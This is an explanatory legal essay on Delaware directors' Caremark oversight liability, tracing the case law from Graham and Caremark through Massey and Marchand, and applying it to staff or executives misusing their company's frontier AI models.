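# Directors' Liability in Delaware for Failing to Oversee Insider Misuse of Frontier AI Models

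## Boards, stockholder suits and insider misuse: the basics

Under Delaware law, stockholders can in rare cases make a company's directors pay for harm that the directors did not cause but, in bad faith, failed to watch for or stop. These claims rest on the directors' oversight duty, also called the Caremark duty after a 1996 decision of the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist court for company disputes. Directors meet this duty by trying in good faith to have a reporting system that reaches the board and by responding to what the system shows. A stockholder can therefore claim either that no such system existed or that the directors consciously ignored it.

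A handful of companies now build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. People inside those companies can often use a model before any customer can, and with fewer restrictions. Could the directors of a Delaware company owe damages if its staff or executives misuse its frontier models and the board either had no means of knowing or knew and did nothing?

### Who runs the company, and whose law applies

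Stockholders elect directors, who act together as a board. Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, a company's business is managed by the board or by people working "under the direction of" the board. Large companies nearly always use the second arrangement. Directors may meet only every month or two, and many have full-time jobs elsewhere. Officers, such as the chief executive and the chief financial officer, run the company from day to day, and employees answer to them. A person can be both a director and an officer, as most chief executives are.

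Directors learn most of what they know about their company from its officers. The statute fully protects a director who relies in good faith on the company's records or on reports from its officers and employees. Without that protection, it would be hard to find anyone to serve. But a director who is told very little can still rely on it in good faith, a gap that the oversight duty partly closes.

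If a company files its charter (its founding document) in Delaware, Delaware law governs what its directors owe it, even if its offices and all its staff are in San Francisco. Under the internal affairs doctrine, only the state of incorporation regulates the relationships among a corporation, its directors, its officers and its stockholders. Holland explained in *Vantagepoint Venture Partners 1996 v. Examen, Inc* (2005), a Delaware Supreme Court decision, that the doctrine is meant to spare companies from inconsistent standards. California had extended its stockholder voting rules to out-of-state companies that did most of their business in California and had mostly Californian investors. The court refused to apply those rules to a Delaware company.

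*Dormancy and Delaware* (2026), a note in the Harvard Law Review, reports that 67 percent of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated in Delaware. It also argues that the internal affairs doctrine is less secure than it looks. Every state follows some version of the doctrine, but the US Supreme Court has never made it a constitutional rule, and recent decisions on interstate commerce may give other states more room to regulate how Delaware companies are governed.

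The internal affairs doctrine covers only a company's internal relationships, so California, New York or Congress can still regulate how an AI developer treats everyone else. Those laws also affect directors' liability in Delaware, because directors breach their duty of loyalty to the company when they knowingly let it break the law.

### Care, loyalty and bad faith

Directors and officers owe the corporation two fiduciary duties, the kind that bind anyone who manages something on another's behalf. Under the duty of care, directors should inform themselves of the material facts before deciding and read critically what management gives them. Under the duty of loyalty, they must put the corporation's interests ahead of their own. A typical breach is selling the company an overpriced building that the director owns. But loyalty also requires good faith, and *The Delaware Way*, an explanatory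 article on the state's corporate law website, explains that a director therefore cannot have the company violate the law to make a profit.

Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors made a decision loyally, carefully and in good faith, and will not second-guess it unless a stockholder overcomes that presumption. The rule protects even decisions that turn out badly, because stockholders want companies to take risks, and directors who expected to pay for every failed product would take very few.

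A director's decision breaches the duty of care only if it is grossly negligent, which *The Delaware Way* describes as a drastic departure from what one would expect of a careful fiduciary. Even then, the director will usually pay nothing. Since 1986, Section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's corporation law has allowed companies to put an exculpation clause in their charters, which removes directors' personal liability to the company or its stockholders for money damages. Under the Delaware Code, the clause cannot cover breaches of loyalty, acts "not in good faith", intentional misconduct, knowing violations of law, improper personal benefits, or unlawful dividends and share repurchases.

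When stockholders cannot sue directors for carelessness, an oversight suit usually has to allege bad faith, which Delaware courts treat as a form of disloyalty. Ordinary self-dealing claims rarely fit, because directors who fail to notice an employee's wrongdoing have rarely made money from it. Bad faith is a demanding standard that requires the directors to have known they were not doing their job. In *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, Zurn (2026) described gross negligence in corporate law as already akin to recklessness, and bad faith as different in kind and more culpable.

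An invented example may help. One AI company's board discusses the security of its models once a year, in a hurry, and never asks who inside the company can use them. Another board receives a memo saying that a team is using the model to break into a competitor's systems, and agrees to leave the memo out of the minutes and do nothing. The damage to the two companies could be identical. If both have exculpation clauses, the first board has a good chance of paying nothing even if a court finds it grossly negligent, while the second is in serious trouble. (The first board is not entirely safe. If it made no effort at all to have a reporting system for a central legal risk, a court might infer bad faith from that.)

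Exculpation clauses protect officers less than directors. A company can extend its clause to certain senior officers, and JD Supra's *Delaware Extends Exculpation Rights to Senior Officers* includes the chief executive, chief financial officer and chief legal officer among them. But the clause cannot protect any officer against a claim brought by the company or on its behalf, so an officer can owe damages for gross negligence in suits where the clause would protect a director.

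### How a derivative suit runs

When an employee's wrongdoing leads to fines and lawsuits, the law treats the company as the victim of the directors' failure. The claim against the directors therefore belongs to the company, and the board decides whether to bring it. Boards seldom sue their own members, so the law provides for derivative suits, in which a stockholder sues on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company. People injured by the misuse receive nothing from such a suit, and their injuries count only to the extent that they caused the company a loss.

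A stockholder usually starts with a books-and-records inspection under Section 220 of the corporation law, which gives stockholders a right to see certain company records before suing. According to the law firm Cooley's *Delaware Amends Section 220* (2025), the stockholder needs good faith and a proper purpose, and the legislature narrowed the right in 2025. Stockholders most want board minutes and presentations, because the complaint they file next must state which directors saw what, when, and what they did about it. General claims about a bad culture are not enough. The records can also hurt the stockholder who asked for them. In the Boeing suit, Zurn could read the documents quoted in the complaint to check that it had described them accurately.

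The complaint must also address the board's right to control the claim. A stockholder is supposed to demand first that the board sue. Most do not, because under Delaware law a stockholder who makes the demand concedes that the board is fit to decide whether to sue. Instead, they argue that demand would be futile because at least half the directors could not judge the proposed suit impartially.

The defendants then move to dismiss, and many oversight suits end at this stage. The judge assumes that the specific facts alleged in the complaint are true and draws reasonable inferences in the stockholder's favour, but the stockholder generally has not yet been able to question witnesses or demand internal emails. A ruling can take many months. Boeing's directors and officers filed their motion in September 2025, and the court ruled in August 2026.

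For demand futility, judges use the test in the Delaware Supreme Court's *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (2021). They go through the board one director at a time and ask:

1. Did this director receive a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct?
2. Does this director face a substantial likelihood of liability on any of the claims?
3. Does this director lack independence from someone who received such a benefit or faces such liability?

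One "yes" is enough to disqualify a director. If at least half the board is disqualified, the stockholder may go ahead without a demand.

On a board of twelve, then, six compromised directors are enough to let a stockholder sue without the board's approval. With all twelve present, a board decision to sue needs seven votes, and only six directors are impartial. Suppose the chief executive sits on such a board and made money by misusing the company's model. Three other directors, who serve on a board committee, read a warning about the misuse and deliberately set it aside. Two more depend on the chief executive for most of their income, which brings the count to six. If one of those two were merely an old friend of the chief executive, the count would be five and the suit would fail, however strong the evidence against the chief executive.

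Facebook's board had nine members, so the stockholder in *Zuckerberg* had to show that at least five could not be impartial. The company did not defend the impartiality of three, including Mark Zuckerberg, so the stockholder needed two more from among four others. The complaint described one of the four, Peter Thiel, as Zuckerberg's close friend and mentor. The Delaware Supreme Court held that Thiel and two of the other three were independent for this purpose, which ended the suit. A friendship or business relationship counts only if it is substantial enough to bias the director's judgment.

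The exculpation clause also matters at this stage. If the charter has the clause, a claim of carelessness creates no substantial likelihood of liability, so the answer to the second question is "no". The court settled this in *Zuckerberg*. Until then, it was arguable that a strong claim of carelessness could excuse demand even if the directors would never have to pay. Now a stockholder who relies on the second question has to show bad faith or some other disloyalty in the complaint, before any trial, both to have a claim for damages and to be allowed to bring it.

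Timing can also change the count, because the test applies to the board in place when the stockholder files the complaint. A company that has replaced half its directors after a scandal may have a board capable of considering a suit against the old ones. That board might still choose not to sue because, as the court pointed out, impartial directors may reasonably decide that even a claim likely to succeed is not worth the company's time and money.

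If the suit survives, the stockholder's lawyers get access to emails and witnesses. The company may still appoint a committee of independent directors to investigate and ask the court to end the case. Otherwise the parties settle, with the court's approval, or go to trial before a single judge without a jury.

### Three kinds of insider misuse

Insider misuse occurs when a company's own staff or executives use or alter its AI model for purposes that the company has not authorised or that the law forbids. The definition excludes customers who misuse the model and hackers who steal it.

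An employee may act for private gain, for example by using an unreleased model to find flaws in banks' software and selling them. The company gains nothing and is arguably a victim. That makes an oversight claim harder, because directors can argue that how much to spend on guarding against dishonest staff is an ordinary business decision. Zurn quoted an earlier ruling that no Delaware case had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk, as opposed to the risk of the company breaking the law. Much will depend on whether a statute requires the company to control access to its models.

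An employee may also break the law for the company's benefit, for example by using the model to extract a competitor's trade secrets or by training it on medical records the company has no right to use. The company itself may then be breaking the law, and may well be profiting from it. The business judgment rule does not protect directors who know about this and let it continue.

An executive might also use or alter the model for personal power. A chief executive might have engineers train the model to favour the chief executive's interests without telling users, or might use it to gather compromising material on directors and officials. The law fits this kind of misuse least well. The person misusing the model may also be the person who reports to the board, and the statute protects directors who rely on those reports in good faith. It is also unclear whether the first *Zuckerberg* question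 would cover such an executive. When the Delaware Supreme Court discussed directors' personal interest under its older test, it described a financial benefit rather than a gain in power. A stockholder would probably have to rely on the other two questions, and therefore on what the remaining directors knew and how far they depended on the executive.

A frontier model can do long stretches of skilled work on its own, so one employee who wants to steal, or to break the law for the company, can do what once took a team of accomplices, any of whom might have refused or talked. An executive who secretly alters the model can influence everyone who relies on it, inside and outside the company. The change may be much harder to find than a change to ordinary software, because nobody can tell how a model will behave just by reading its code.

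## 1963 to 2011: from waiting for warnings to a duty to have a reporting system

In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers Mfg. Co.* (1963), stockholders of an electrical-equipment maker sued its directors over a price-fixing scheme that employees had run without the board's knowledge. The Delaware Supreme Court refused to recognise an oversight duty, and the stockholders lost. Over the next half-century, Delaware courts came to require boards to have a reporting system, but they also made it very hard to win damages from directors who had a poor one.

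The wrongdoers in these cases range from sales staff to a chief executive, and most were trying to make money for the company. Their motive matters for AI developers, whose staff can misuse a model for their employer's benefit or at its expense.

### Price-fixing at Allis-Chalmers

Allis-Chalmers had more than 31,000 employees, 24 plants and 145 sales offices, and it delegated decisions to the lowest level it could. Department managers ordinarily set the prices of their own products. The fourteen directors met for several hours every month except October. They reviewed each department's profit targets once a year and sometimes discussed price levels in general, but they took no part in pricing particular products.

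Starting in 1956, some Allis-Chalmers employees conspired with other manufacturers to fix prices and rig bids to electric utilities and government agencies. The company and four of its employees, including the head of the division that made the equipment, pleaded guilty to federal antitrust charges. None of the four was a director. The scheme presumably made the company money until the government found out. Allis-Chalmers does not seem to have punished the people involved, since three of the four still worked there and the fourth was a consultant when the shareholder suit reached the Delaware Supreme Court.

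The stockholders first alleged that the directors knew about the scheme, or at least knew enough to be suspicious. Their best evidence was two federal orders from 1937, in which the company had agreed not to fix prices on certain equipment. Only three directors had heard of the orders, and all three had concluded that the company had done nothing wrong in the 1930s and had consented only to avoid the trouble of contesting the case. The court held that in these circumstances the orders were "notice of nothing".

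The court rejected the remaining argument, that the directors should have had a system of watchfulness anyway, one that would have caught the scheme in time to stop it. It held that directors may rely on their subordinates' honesty, and need not "install and operate a corporate system of espionage", until something makes them suspicious. The company was so large that its directors could not know all its employees and had to confine themselves to broad policy. The court also knew of no rule requiring directors to assume, without any justification, that their employees were would-be criminals.

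The directors did act once they had a warning, which helped them. In the summer of 1959, newspapers reported that the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity producer, wanted an investigation of identical bids. The director in charge of that part of the business looked into it and found nothing. After a grand jury summoned some employees that November, the company's lawyers investigated further, and the company told those employees to tell the whole truth. By the following February, the lawyers were meeting with staff in every area where price-fixing was possible.

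The stockholders had obtained the papers the board received about the scheme, but the trial judge refused them the rest, partly because they had not yet shown that any director was liable. The four employees declined to answer questions for fear of incriminating themselves. The Supreme Court upheld the judge's rulings on both the papers and the employees' refusal to answer.

This rule rewards ignorance, because a board with no reporting system will receive fewer warnings than a board with a good one and so will less often have to act. But in one respect the Delaware Supreme Court was stricter in 1963 than it is now. It said that directors would be liable if they ignored obvious danger signs "either willfully or through inattention". Today, inattention alone would rarely make a director liable.

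### Kickbacks at Caremark

Caremark International treated patients outside hospitals, with therapies including infusions, growth hormone and haemophilia drugs. Medicare and Medicaid, the US public health-insurance programmes, paid for much of this care. Federal law forbids health care providers from paying for referrals of patients covered by those programmes. Caremark had consulting and research contracts with doctors, some of whom also prescribed its products. Such contracts were not illegal in themselves, but they could easily be used to disguise kickbacks.

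In 1994 a federal grand jury in Minnesota charged Caremark, two of its officers below the chief executive, and others with breaking the referral law. According to the indictment, a Minneapolis doctor had received more than $1.1 million to distribute a growth hormone that Caremark sold, and had done almost none of the consulting required by one of his agreements. Caremark eventually pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid a total of about $250 million to the government, private insurers and others. As at Allis-Chalmers, the people accused worked below the top of the company, and their alleged conduct would have brought it business.

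Stockholders sued the directors on Caremark's behalf, and the two sides agreed to a settlement in which the directors would pay nothing. An early proposal would have made directors who were also officers give up stock options, but the parties dropped it. Caremark promised to tighten its rules on payments to doctors and to create a compliance and ethics committee of four directors that would meet at least four times a year, although the board already had a committee that oversaw compliance.

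In *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, Chancellor William Allen (1996), the head of the Court of Chancery, had to estimate what the claims were worth before he could approve the settlement. Their value depended on what the law expected of directors who had not known about the kickbacks. Allen could not overrule the Supreme Court's 1963 decision, so he read it narrowly, to mean only that directors and senior officers do nothing wrong by assuming that employees are honest when they have no grounds to suspect deception. He did not think it allowed a board to go without any means of finding out what was happening in the company, and he predicted that the Supreme Court of 1996 would agree.

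Allen had several reasons for this prediction. In a series of takeover cases since the 1980s, the Supreme Court had shown that it took the board's role seriously. The Delaware statute makes the board responsible for supervising the company, which it cannot do without relevant and timely information. In 1991, new federal sentencing guidelines had sharply raised the penalties for corporate crime, while offering reductions to companies with programmes for detecting and reporting violations. He thought no rational director acting in good faith could disregard these penalties and reductions.

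Allen concluded that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has an information and reporting system that the board considers adequate. The system should give senior managers and the board accurate information in time to judge the company's legal compliance and business performance. The level of detail is a business judgment. He also accepted that even a well-designed system would sometimes miss violations, and that senior people would sometimes be misled. A stockholder would also have to address causation, since a better system might not have prevented the loss.

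Directors could fall well short of this ideal without being liable. Allen wrote that "only a sustained or systematic failure of the board to exercise oversight" would show the lack of good faith that liability required, and he gave the example of an utter failure to try to have a reasonable reporting system. He called such claims "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff. He thought a demanding test was probably good for stockholders, because it would make able people more willing to serve as directors while still giving them a reason to do the job properly.

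Caremark's directors easily met this standard. Since 1989 the company and its predecessor had kept a written guide to contracts with doctors. Lawyers reviewed and updated the guide, and every version prohibited payment for referrals. Regional officers had to approve each contract, and employees had a confidential hotline for reporting illegal conduct. The outside auditor had reported no material weaknesses in the company's controls, and lawyers had advised the directors that the contracts were lawful. Allen described the claims as "extremely weak" and approved the settlement.

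Both sides wanted Allen to approve the settlement, and nobody was arguing that the directors should pay, so the passage that gave the Caremark duty its name did not decide a contested claim. Allen warned that his account of the facts did not deserve the respect that courts give to findings after a trial, and he wrote that a director who neglected this duty might be liable "in theory at least". The Delaware Supreme Court did not say whether he was right about the duty until ten years later.

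The opinion also leaves unclear whether a board should answer for failing to notice an employee whose main victim is the company, a question that matters for insider misuse. One of the disasters Allen mentioned to show why boards need information was at Kidder, Peabody, a securities firm damaged by a highly paid trader who had reported phantom trades. But in describing when directors might be liable, Allen referred only to losses from breaking "applicable legal standards".

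### Disney and the meaning of bad faith

Allen treated oversight as part of the duty of care. This created a problem, because if poor oversight were only a form of carelessness, a company could eliminate liability for it by amending its charter. Caremark had an exculpation clause, and its directors argued that the clause would have defeated the suit.

The courts did not settle what counted as bad faith, which no such clause can excuse, until a dispute over pay at The Walt Disney Company. Disney hired Michael Ovitz, a Hollywood agent, as its president in 1995 and dismissed him fourteen months later with severance worth about $130 million. Stockholders sued, alleging that the directors had barely looked at his contract. In 2003 the Court of Chancery let the suit proceed because the complaint, if true, described directors who had consciously disregarded their responsibilities. After a trial,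 it found in 2005 that the directors had fallen well short of good practice but had not acted in bad faith. The Supreme Court agreed in 2006.

The Disney ruling separated bad faith from gross negligence. Five months later, in *Stone v. Ritter*, Holland (2006) quoted three examples of bad faith from that ruling: a fiduciary deliberately acts for a purpose other than the company's best interests, acts with intent to break the law, or intentionally does nothing despite knowing of a duty to act.

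Deliberate inaction is the example that fits a board's failure of oversight, and the Supreme Court built on it in *Stone*. One of the other two examples, acting for a purpose other than the company's interests, would cover an executive who secretly trained a company's AI model to serve the executive's own ambitions, whether or not any money changed hands.

### AmSouth and the two kinds of claim

In August 2000 Louis Hamric, a lawyer, and Victor Nance, an investment adviser, asked a Tennessee branch of AmSouth Bank to open accounts for investors in overseas medical clinics. The venture was a Ponzi scheme. Nance had persuaded more than forty of his clients to invest, and the branch agreed to pass on their monthly interest. The scheme collapsed in March 2002, when the interest payments stopped.

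US banks must report transactions of $5,000 or more if they have reason to suspect that the money is illegal. At least one AmSouth employee had suspected Hamric in 2000, but the bank did not file its reports in time. In 2004 AmSouth paid a $40 million fine and a $10 million civil penalty, reportedly the largest of its kind. Outsiders had committed the fraud, and the bank's own offence was its staff's failure to report it. AmSouth probably gained little from a few dozen accounts at one branch.

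Stockholders sued fifteen present and former directors without first asking the board to sue. They conceded that no red flags, or clear warnings of illegality, had reached the directors, so their whole case was that the board had failed to set up the controls that the law required. The Supreme Court used the occasion to adopt the standard from the Caremark opinion. According to Holland, directors can be liable for a failure of oversight in two situations:

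- They "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls". This is a no-system claim, which lawyers often call the first prong.
- They had such a system but "consciously failed to monitor or oversee its operations", and so prevented themselves from learning of problems that needed their attention. This is an ignored-warning claim, or the second prong.

Stockholders could have brought a no-system claim if AmSouth's directors had never arranged for anyone to report money laundering to them. They could have brought the second kind of claim if the directors had arranged for reports and then knowingly stopped reading them. That second kind also covers directors who read a report, understand that the company is breaking the law and do nothing, because Holland added that directors are disloyal when they fail to act "in the face of a known duty to act".

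In both situations the stockholder must show that the directors knew they were not doing their duty. Holland explained that this kind of bad faith breaches the duty of loyalty, because good faith is part of loyalty and not a separate third duty. A director can therefore be disloyal without a financial conflict of interest. The reasoning is that loyalty requires an honest belief that one is acting in the company's interests, and directors who knowingly neglect their job do not have that belief.

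Because oversight now falls under the duty of loyalty rather than the duty of care, an exculpation clause no longer protects directors who lose an oversight suit, and they can be liable for damages. But the change also requires a stockholder to prove that the directors had a culpable state of mind, which is much harder than proving that their supervision was inadequate.

AmSouth's stockholders fell far short of that standard. Their complaint relied on a report by KPMG, the accounting firm that had reviewed the bank's controls after the penalties. KPMG found many faults, but it also described a compliance department of nineteen people, a committee to oversee suspicious activity, and an officer who had presented to the board every year for five years. A board committee had reviewed the compliance programme each quarter. Holland concluded that the stockholders were trying "to equate a bad outcome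 with bad faith".

The Treasury's financial-crimes unit, however, found when it imposed the penalty that AmSouth's programme "lacked adequate board and management oversight". AmSouth neither admitted nor denied this, and the suit still failed. Directors can therefore avoid liability even when a regulator is right that the board supervised a risk badly.

On this reasoning, directors were fairly safe from a claim that they had no reporting system if their company had a compliance department and a yearly presentation, however poorly the department worked. This was the usual view until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), when the Delaware Supreme Court required more of boards whose companies face one central safety risk.

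### Citigroup's losses and the limits of oversight

Caremark and AmSouth had both broken the law. When the market for subprime mortgages, home loans to people with weak credit, collapsed in 2007 and 2008, stockholders tried to apply the oversight duty to losses that did not depend on anyone having broken it. In *In re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation* (2009), they accused the bank's directors and officers of ignoring warnings about its exposure to these loans, which cost it billions of dollars. The warnings were mostly public signs of trouble, such as the failure of mortgage lenders and downgrades by credit-rating agencies. William Chandler, who had succeeded Allen as chancellor, dismissed the oversight claims. (A claim about the departing chief executive's exit package survived.)

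Chandler reasoned that the warnings suggested the housing market was getting worse, but not that anyone at Citigroup was breaking the law or that the directors knew they were neglecting their duties. Like AmSouth, Citigroup had a system, including a board committee responsible for overseeing risk. The stockholders were in effect complaining that the directors had seen the same news as everyone else and drawn the wrong conclusion.

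He also thought that courts were badly placed to judge such a complaint. Banks make money by taking financial risks, and even sensible risks sometimes go wrong. After a crash, a judge can hardly tell a foolish risk from a reasonable one that lost money. The business judgment rule exists largely to stop judges from trying, and it would give directors very little protection if stockholders could sue over the same decision by calling it a failure to monitor risk.

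Chandler distinguished Citigroup from the insurer AIG. Two weeks earlier, another judge of his court had allowed claims to proceed against some of AIG's former executives over alleged large-scale fraud. Chandler reasoned that watching for fraud and crime among employees is a different task from deciding how much business risk a company should bear. He did not rule out claims about business risk, but he left little room for them.

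Allen wanted boards to receive information about both business performance and legal compliance, but only failures of legal compliance have given stockholders much basis to sue. Business risk is the risk that a lawful activity turns out badly, and courts generally do not hold directors liable for misjudging it. Legal-compliance risk is the risk that the company breaks the law. Crimes against the company itself are hard to classify this way, and judges later had to decide which category hacking belonged in.

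The distinction between lawbreaking and business risk can seem odd, because Citigroup lost far more than Caremark or AmSouth did, and its stockholders probably cared more about the size of the loss than about whether a statute was involved. The best defence of the distinction is practical. A judge can consult the law to decide whether a company broke it, but has no comparable text for deciding how many mortgages a bank should hold.

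### Massey and profit from lawbreaking

Massey Energy was the sixth-largest coal producer in the United States. On 5 April 2010 an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. It was the country's deadliest mining accident in forty years. An investigation for the state's governor blamed the company's management and found poor ventilation, badly maintained water sprayers and too little of the crushed limestone that keeps coal dust from igniting. Federal inspectors took 1,803 dust samples after the explosion, and about 79 percent did not meet the rules.

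Massey's directors had received warnings. Two miners died in a fire at another Massey mine in 2006, and in 2008 the company pleaded guilty to crimes that included a wilful safety violation resulting in death. That year it also paid $20 million to settle claims that it had broken its water-pollution permits about 4,500 times. A jury had awarded $2 million to a safety inspector who said that Massey fired him for reporting violations. Federal citations for safety violations at its mines rose every year from 2005 to 2009, when Massey received 10,653 citations and orders.

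Don Blankenship, Massey Energy's chief executive for a decade, was openly contemptuous of the federal mine-safety agency. In a 2005 memo he told mine superintendents to ignore requests to do anything except "run coal", including requests to build structures that help ventilate a mine. Days later he said in a second memo that he had not meant to put profit ahead of safety. The board kept him in charge until the end of 2010. Its lead independent director agreed with him that the agency was biased against non-union mines.

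The board had a reporting system. To settle an earlier derivative suit, it had set up a safety and environmental committee in 2008 that had to report to the directors every quarter. A claim that the board had no such system would therefore have been difficult. But the stockholders who sued after the explosion alleged that Blankenship and his managers, who ran the company, had deliberately broken the law to increase production and profits, and that the other directors had known about the violations and made only a token effort to stop them.

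The leading opinion in the dispute, like the Caremark opinion, did not decide whether anyone was liable. Massey had agreed to a merger with Alpha Natural Resources, a rival with a better safety record, and the stockholders wanted the court to block it because the board had not tried to preserve the value of their claims. Strine (2011), in *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation*, refused to block the merger, ruling five days after the last submissions and one day before the stockholders were due to vote. He had to consider how strong the claims were, and he thought they would probably survive a motion to dismiss.

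"Delaware law does not charter law breakers", Strine wrote. The state's corporation statute lets people form companies for "lawful business" and "lawful acts", so a director or officer cannot be loyal to a company while knowingly making it seek profit through crime. A stockholder claim that directors or officers did this is now called a Massey claim, or lawbreaking claim. The rule applies even if the crime would be profitable, so a board that chose to pay fines because they would cost less than ventilation would still be disloyal.

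This is also why Massey's directors could not use Citigroup's defence. A court will not ask whether a bank took on too much mortgage risk, because the law leaves that decision to the board, but the law did not let Massey's board decide whether to obey mine-safety rules.

The directors replied that the company's violation rate was close to the industry average, and that citations had increased because the agency was inspecting mines more aggressively. Strine accepted that this might matter at a trial about what each director had believed, but he gave it little weight so early in the suit, when he had to draw inferences in the stockholders' favour. He compared the argument to a child telling its parents that all the other children were getting caught shoplifting. Directors of a company that had already pleaded guilty could not take comfort in committees and new safety programmes if they knew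 the violations were continuing.

Massey's managers believed they understood mine safety better than the inspectors did, but Strine made no exception for companies that know more than the government. Directors who dislike a law may lobby to change it, but until it changes they must try in good faith to have the company comply. The same duty would apply to directors of a frontier AI developer. Its executives might well think they know more than their regulators, and with better reason than Massey's managers had, since few outsiders know the models as well as the people who built them.

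Strine was much less hopeful about what the stockholders would recover. Their expert estimated that the disaster and its aftermath had cost Massey between $900 million and $1.4 billion, but Strine thought the claims against the directors and officers were worth far less. The stockholders would have to prove what each person knew and intended, and the independent directors had weaker motives than the managers for putting profit ahead of the law. If the stockholders won, insurance might not cover deliberate wrongdoing, and even the wealthier directors might be unable to pay a sum that mattered to a company of Massey's size.

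After the merger closed, the suit was inactive for five years before the defendants moved to dismiss it. The Delaware Court of Chancery ended the case in 2017 in *In re Massey Energy Co. Derivative & Class Action Litigation*. Stockholders who exchange their shares in a merger generally lose the right to sue on the old company's behalf, so the court dismissed the derivative claim without deciding whether anyone at Massey had been disloyal.

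## 2019 and 2020: Marchand and the risks a board must watch itself

Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice-cream maker, had a sanitation manual, outside auditors and regular government inspections. In 2015 listeria bacteria in its products infected eight people, three of whom died. A stockholder sued the directors for having no reporting system for food safety. Such a claim looked weak after the AmSouth decision, and the Court of Chancery dismissed the suit in 2018.

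In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Strine (2019), by then chief justice of the Delaware Supreme Court, reversed that dismissal. He called food safety "mission critical" for an ice-cream company and held that directors must try to set up a board-level system to monitor such a risk, even if managers have their own procedures. Over the next fourteen months, the Court of Chancery let oversight suits proceed against directors of a drug developer, a vehicle-parts maker and a drug distributor. All four rulings came on motions to dismiss, before the plaintiffs had to prove their allegations.

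### The outbreak at Blue Bell

The Kruse family had run Blue Bell since 1919. Paul Kruse became chief executive in 2004 and also chairman in 2014. The company made ice cream and a few related products, such as frozen yogurt, at plants in Texas, Oklahoma and Alabama. Federal rules required it to have a written food-safety plan, identify possible hazards and assign suitable company officials to monitor its precautions.

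In July 2009, Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspectors saw condensation at Blue Bell's Texas plant dripping into cartons that were waiting to be filled. Kruse assured them that the company took condensation seriously. They returned ten months later and found ten violations, including another drip and a spider's web near the ingredients. State inspectors found similar faults in Alabama.

Blue Bell's managers also knew that listeria was in the plants. The company had five positive tests in 2013 and ten in 2014. In January 2014 an outside laboratory twice reported listeria at the Oklahoma plant, the second time five days before a board meeting. The minutes of that meeting mention neither report, and the February and March minutes do not mention listeria. In April more tests came back positive, but the minutes record only that the directors "discussed briefly" the operations of two plants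 and heard about a good report from the Texas environmental regulator. In September Greg Bridges, the vice president of operations, told the board that a sanitation audit had gone well. The minutes contain no other discussion of food safety before the first recall.

On 13 February 2015, Blue Bell learned that Texas health officials had found listeria in its samples. The board met six days later and did not discuss it. Blue Bell began a limited recall on 23 February. According to the complaint and the minutes, the directors first discussed the problem two days later. They left the response to management. In March, after health officials suspected a link between Blue Bell's products and infections in Kansas, the board passed a resolution supporting Kruse and encouraging the staff to make a wholesome product. Blue Bell recalled all its products on 20 April.

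The company stopped production at all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workers. It then ran so short of cash that it had to give an investment fund the right to buy 42 percent of its shares. The dilution hurt the existing stockholders, one of whom inspected the company's records and sued.

### What the board lacked

Joseph Slights, the Court of Chancery judge who dismissed the suit, had noted that Blue Bell had written procedures and an outside laboratory and auditor, and that its managers regularly reported to the board on operations. He thought the stockholder's real complaint was about how well this system worked, which was not enough under the AmSouth decision.

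Strine agreed that courts should not grade a board's system after the fact, but he saw no sign that Blue Bell's board had one. The manual, the tests and the audits all belonged to management. From the complaint and the records behind it, he counted what was missing at board level before the outbreak:

- No board committee dealt with food safety.
- No regular process or rule required managers to keep the board informed about it.
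- The board had no schedule, such as every quarter or twice a year, for considering it.
- Managers received warnings over a crucial period, and the minutes contain no evidence that they passed these on.
- Managers gave the board some favourable information but withheld important reports that painted a much worse picture.
- The minutes do not suggest that the board regularly discussed food safety.

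A board could create the committee, the rule and the schedule at a single meeting, with very little effort. Strine observed that stockholders usually lose these cases because they have to concede that the board had some form of oversight, such as a relevant committee, regular reports on the risk, or its own outside monitors. AmSouth's board, for example, had a relevant committee.

Blue Bell's directors replied that the company had to meet federal and state food-safety rules, and that government inspectors regularly visited its plants and reported the results to management. Strine answered that such rules are not usually aimed at the board. Managers who follow some of them may be doing their own jobs, at least nominally, but that does not show that the directors had set up a way to learn about food safety.

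The directors also stressed that managers regularly discussed "operational issues" with them. Strine pointed out that managers probably mention some operational issue at every board meeting of every company. If that were enough, no board could fail the test. The managers also chose to tell the board about the good audit and not the positive listeria tests. A mandatory reporting rule would have removed that choice, which matters most when the managers' own conduct is the problem.

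The stockholder had a separate claim against Kruse and Bridges for disregarding the contamination. To pursue it, he had to show that the board could not impartially decide whether to sue them. One director, who represented the new investor, held five of the board's fifteen votes. Slights had found that directors with seven votes were too close to the Kruse family, but the stockholder needed eight.

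Strine concluded that the eighth was W.J. Rankin, a retired chief financial officer. Kruse's father had hired Rankin as an assistant in 1981, and the family later led a campaign that raised more than $450,000 to name a college building after him. Rankin had voted to take the chairmanship away from Kruse, even after Kruse threatened to resign as chief executive, but Strine thought that suing someone was a much more serious step than outvoting them. Zeberkiewicz and Greco (2020) grouped this part of the ruling with other Delaware decisions that examine directors' long-standing social ties. Such ties do not always disqualify a director, as the *Zuckerberg* ruling showed in 2021.

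### How silence became evidence

The directors of Allis-Chalmers avoided liability in 1963 because they did not know about the wrongdoing. In Marchand, Blue Bell's directors had heard nothing about listeria, but that lack of knowledge supported the stockholder's claim against them.

The argument depends on several inferences. The minutes contain no report to the board about listeria, so managers probably did not make one. Bad test results and inspection reports had been arriving for years, and if none reached the directors, the company probably had no rule or routine for sending them. Directors who made no effort to stay informed about the company's most important safety risk had probably not tried in good faith to do their job. Each inference could be wrong, since minutes are brief and directors also talk between meetings, but on a motion to dismiss the court draws reasonable inferences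 in the stockholder's favor.

Laster (2020), in *Hughes v. Hu*, extended the argument to documents that a company failed to produce. Kandi Technologies, a Delaware company based in China, sold parts for electric vehicles. After a stockholder demanded its records, Kandi produced some and formally agreed that anything else he had requested either did not exist or was legally privileged. According to minutes from May 2014, the board's audit committee had reviewed a document on how to approve transactions with insiders. Kandi never produced it, so Laster inferred that the committee had not received or reviewed it. He went further with a policy that the committee had supposedly approved three weeks later, inferring that it did not exist. A company has good reason to produce documents that would clear its directors, so a judge may reasonably infer that missing ones do not exist.

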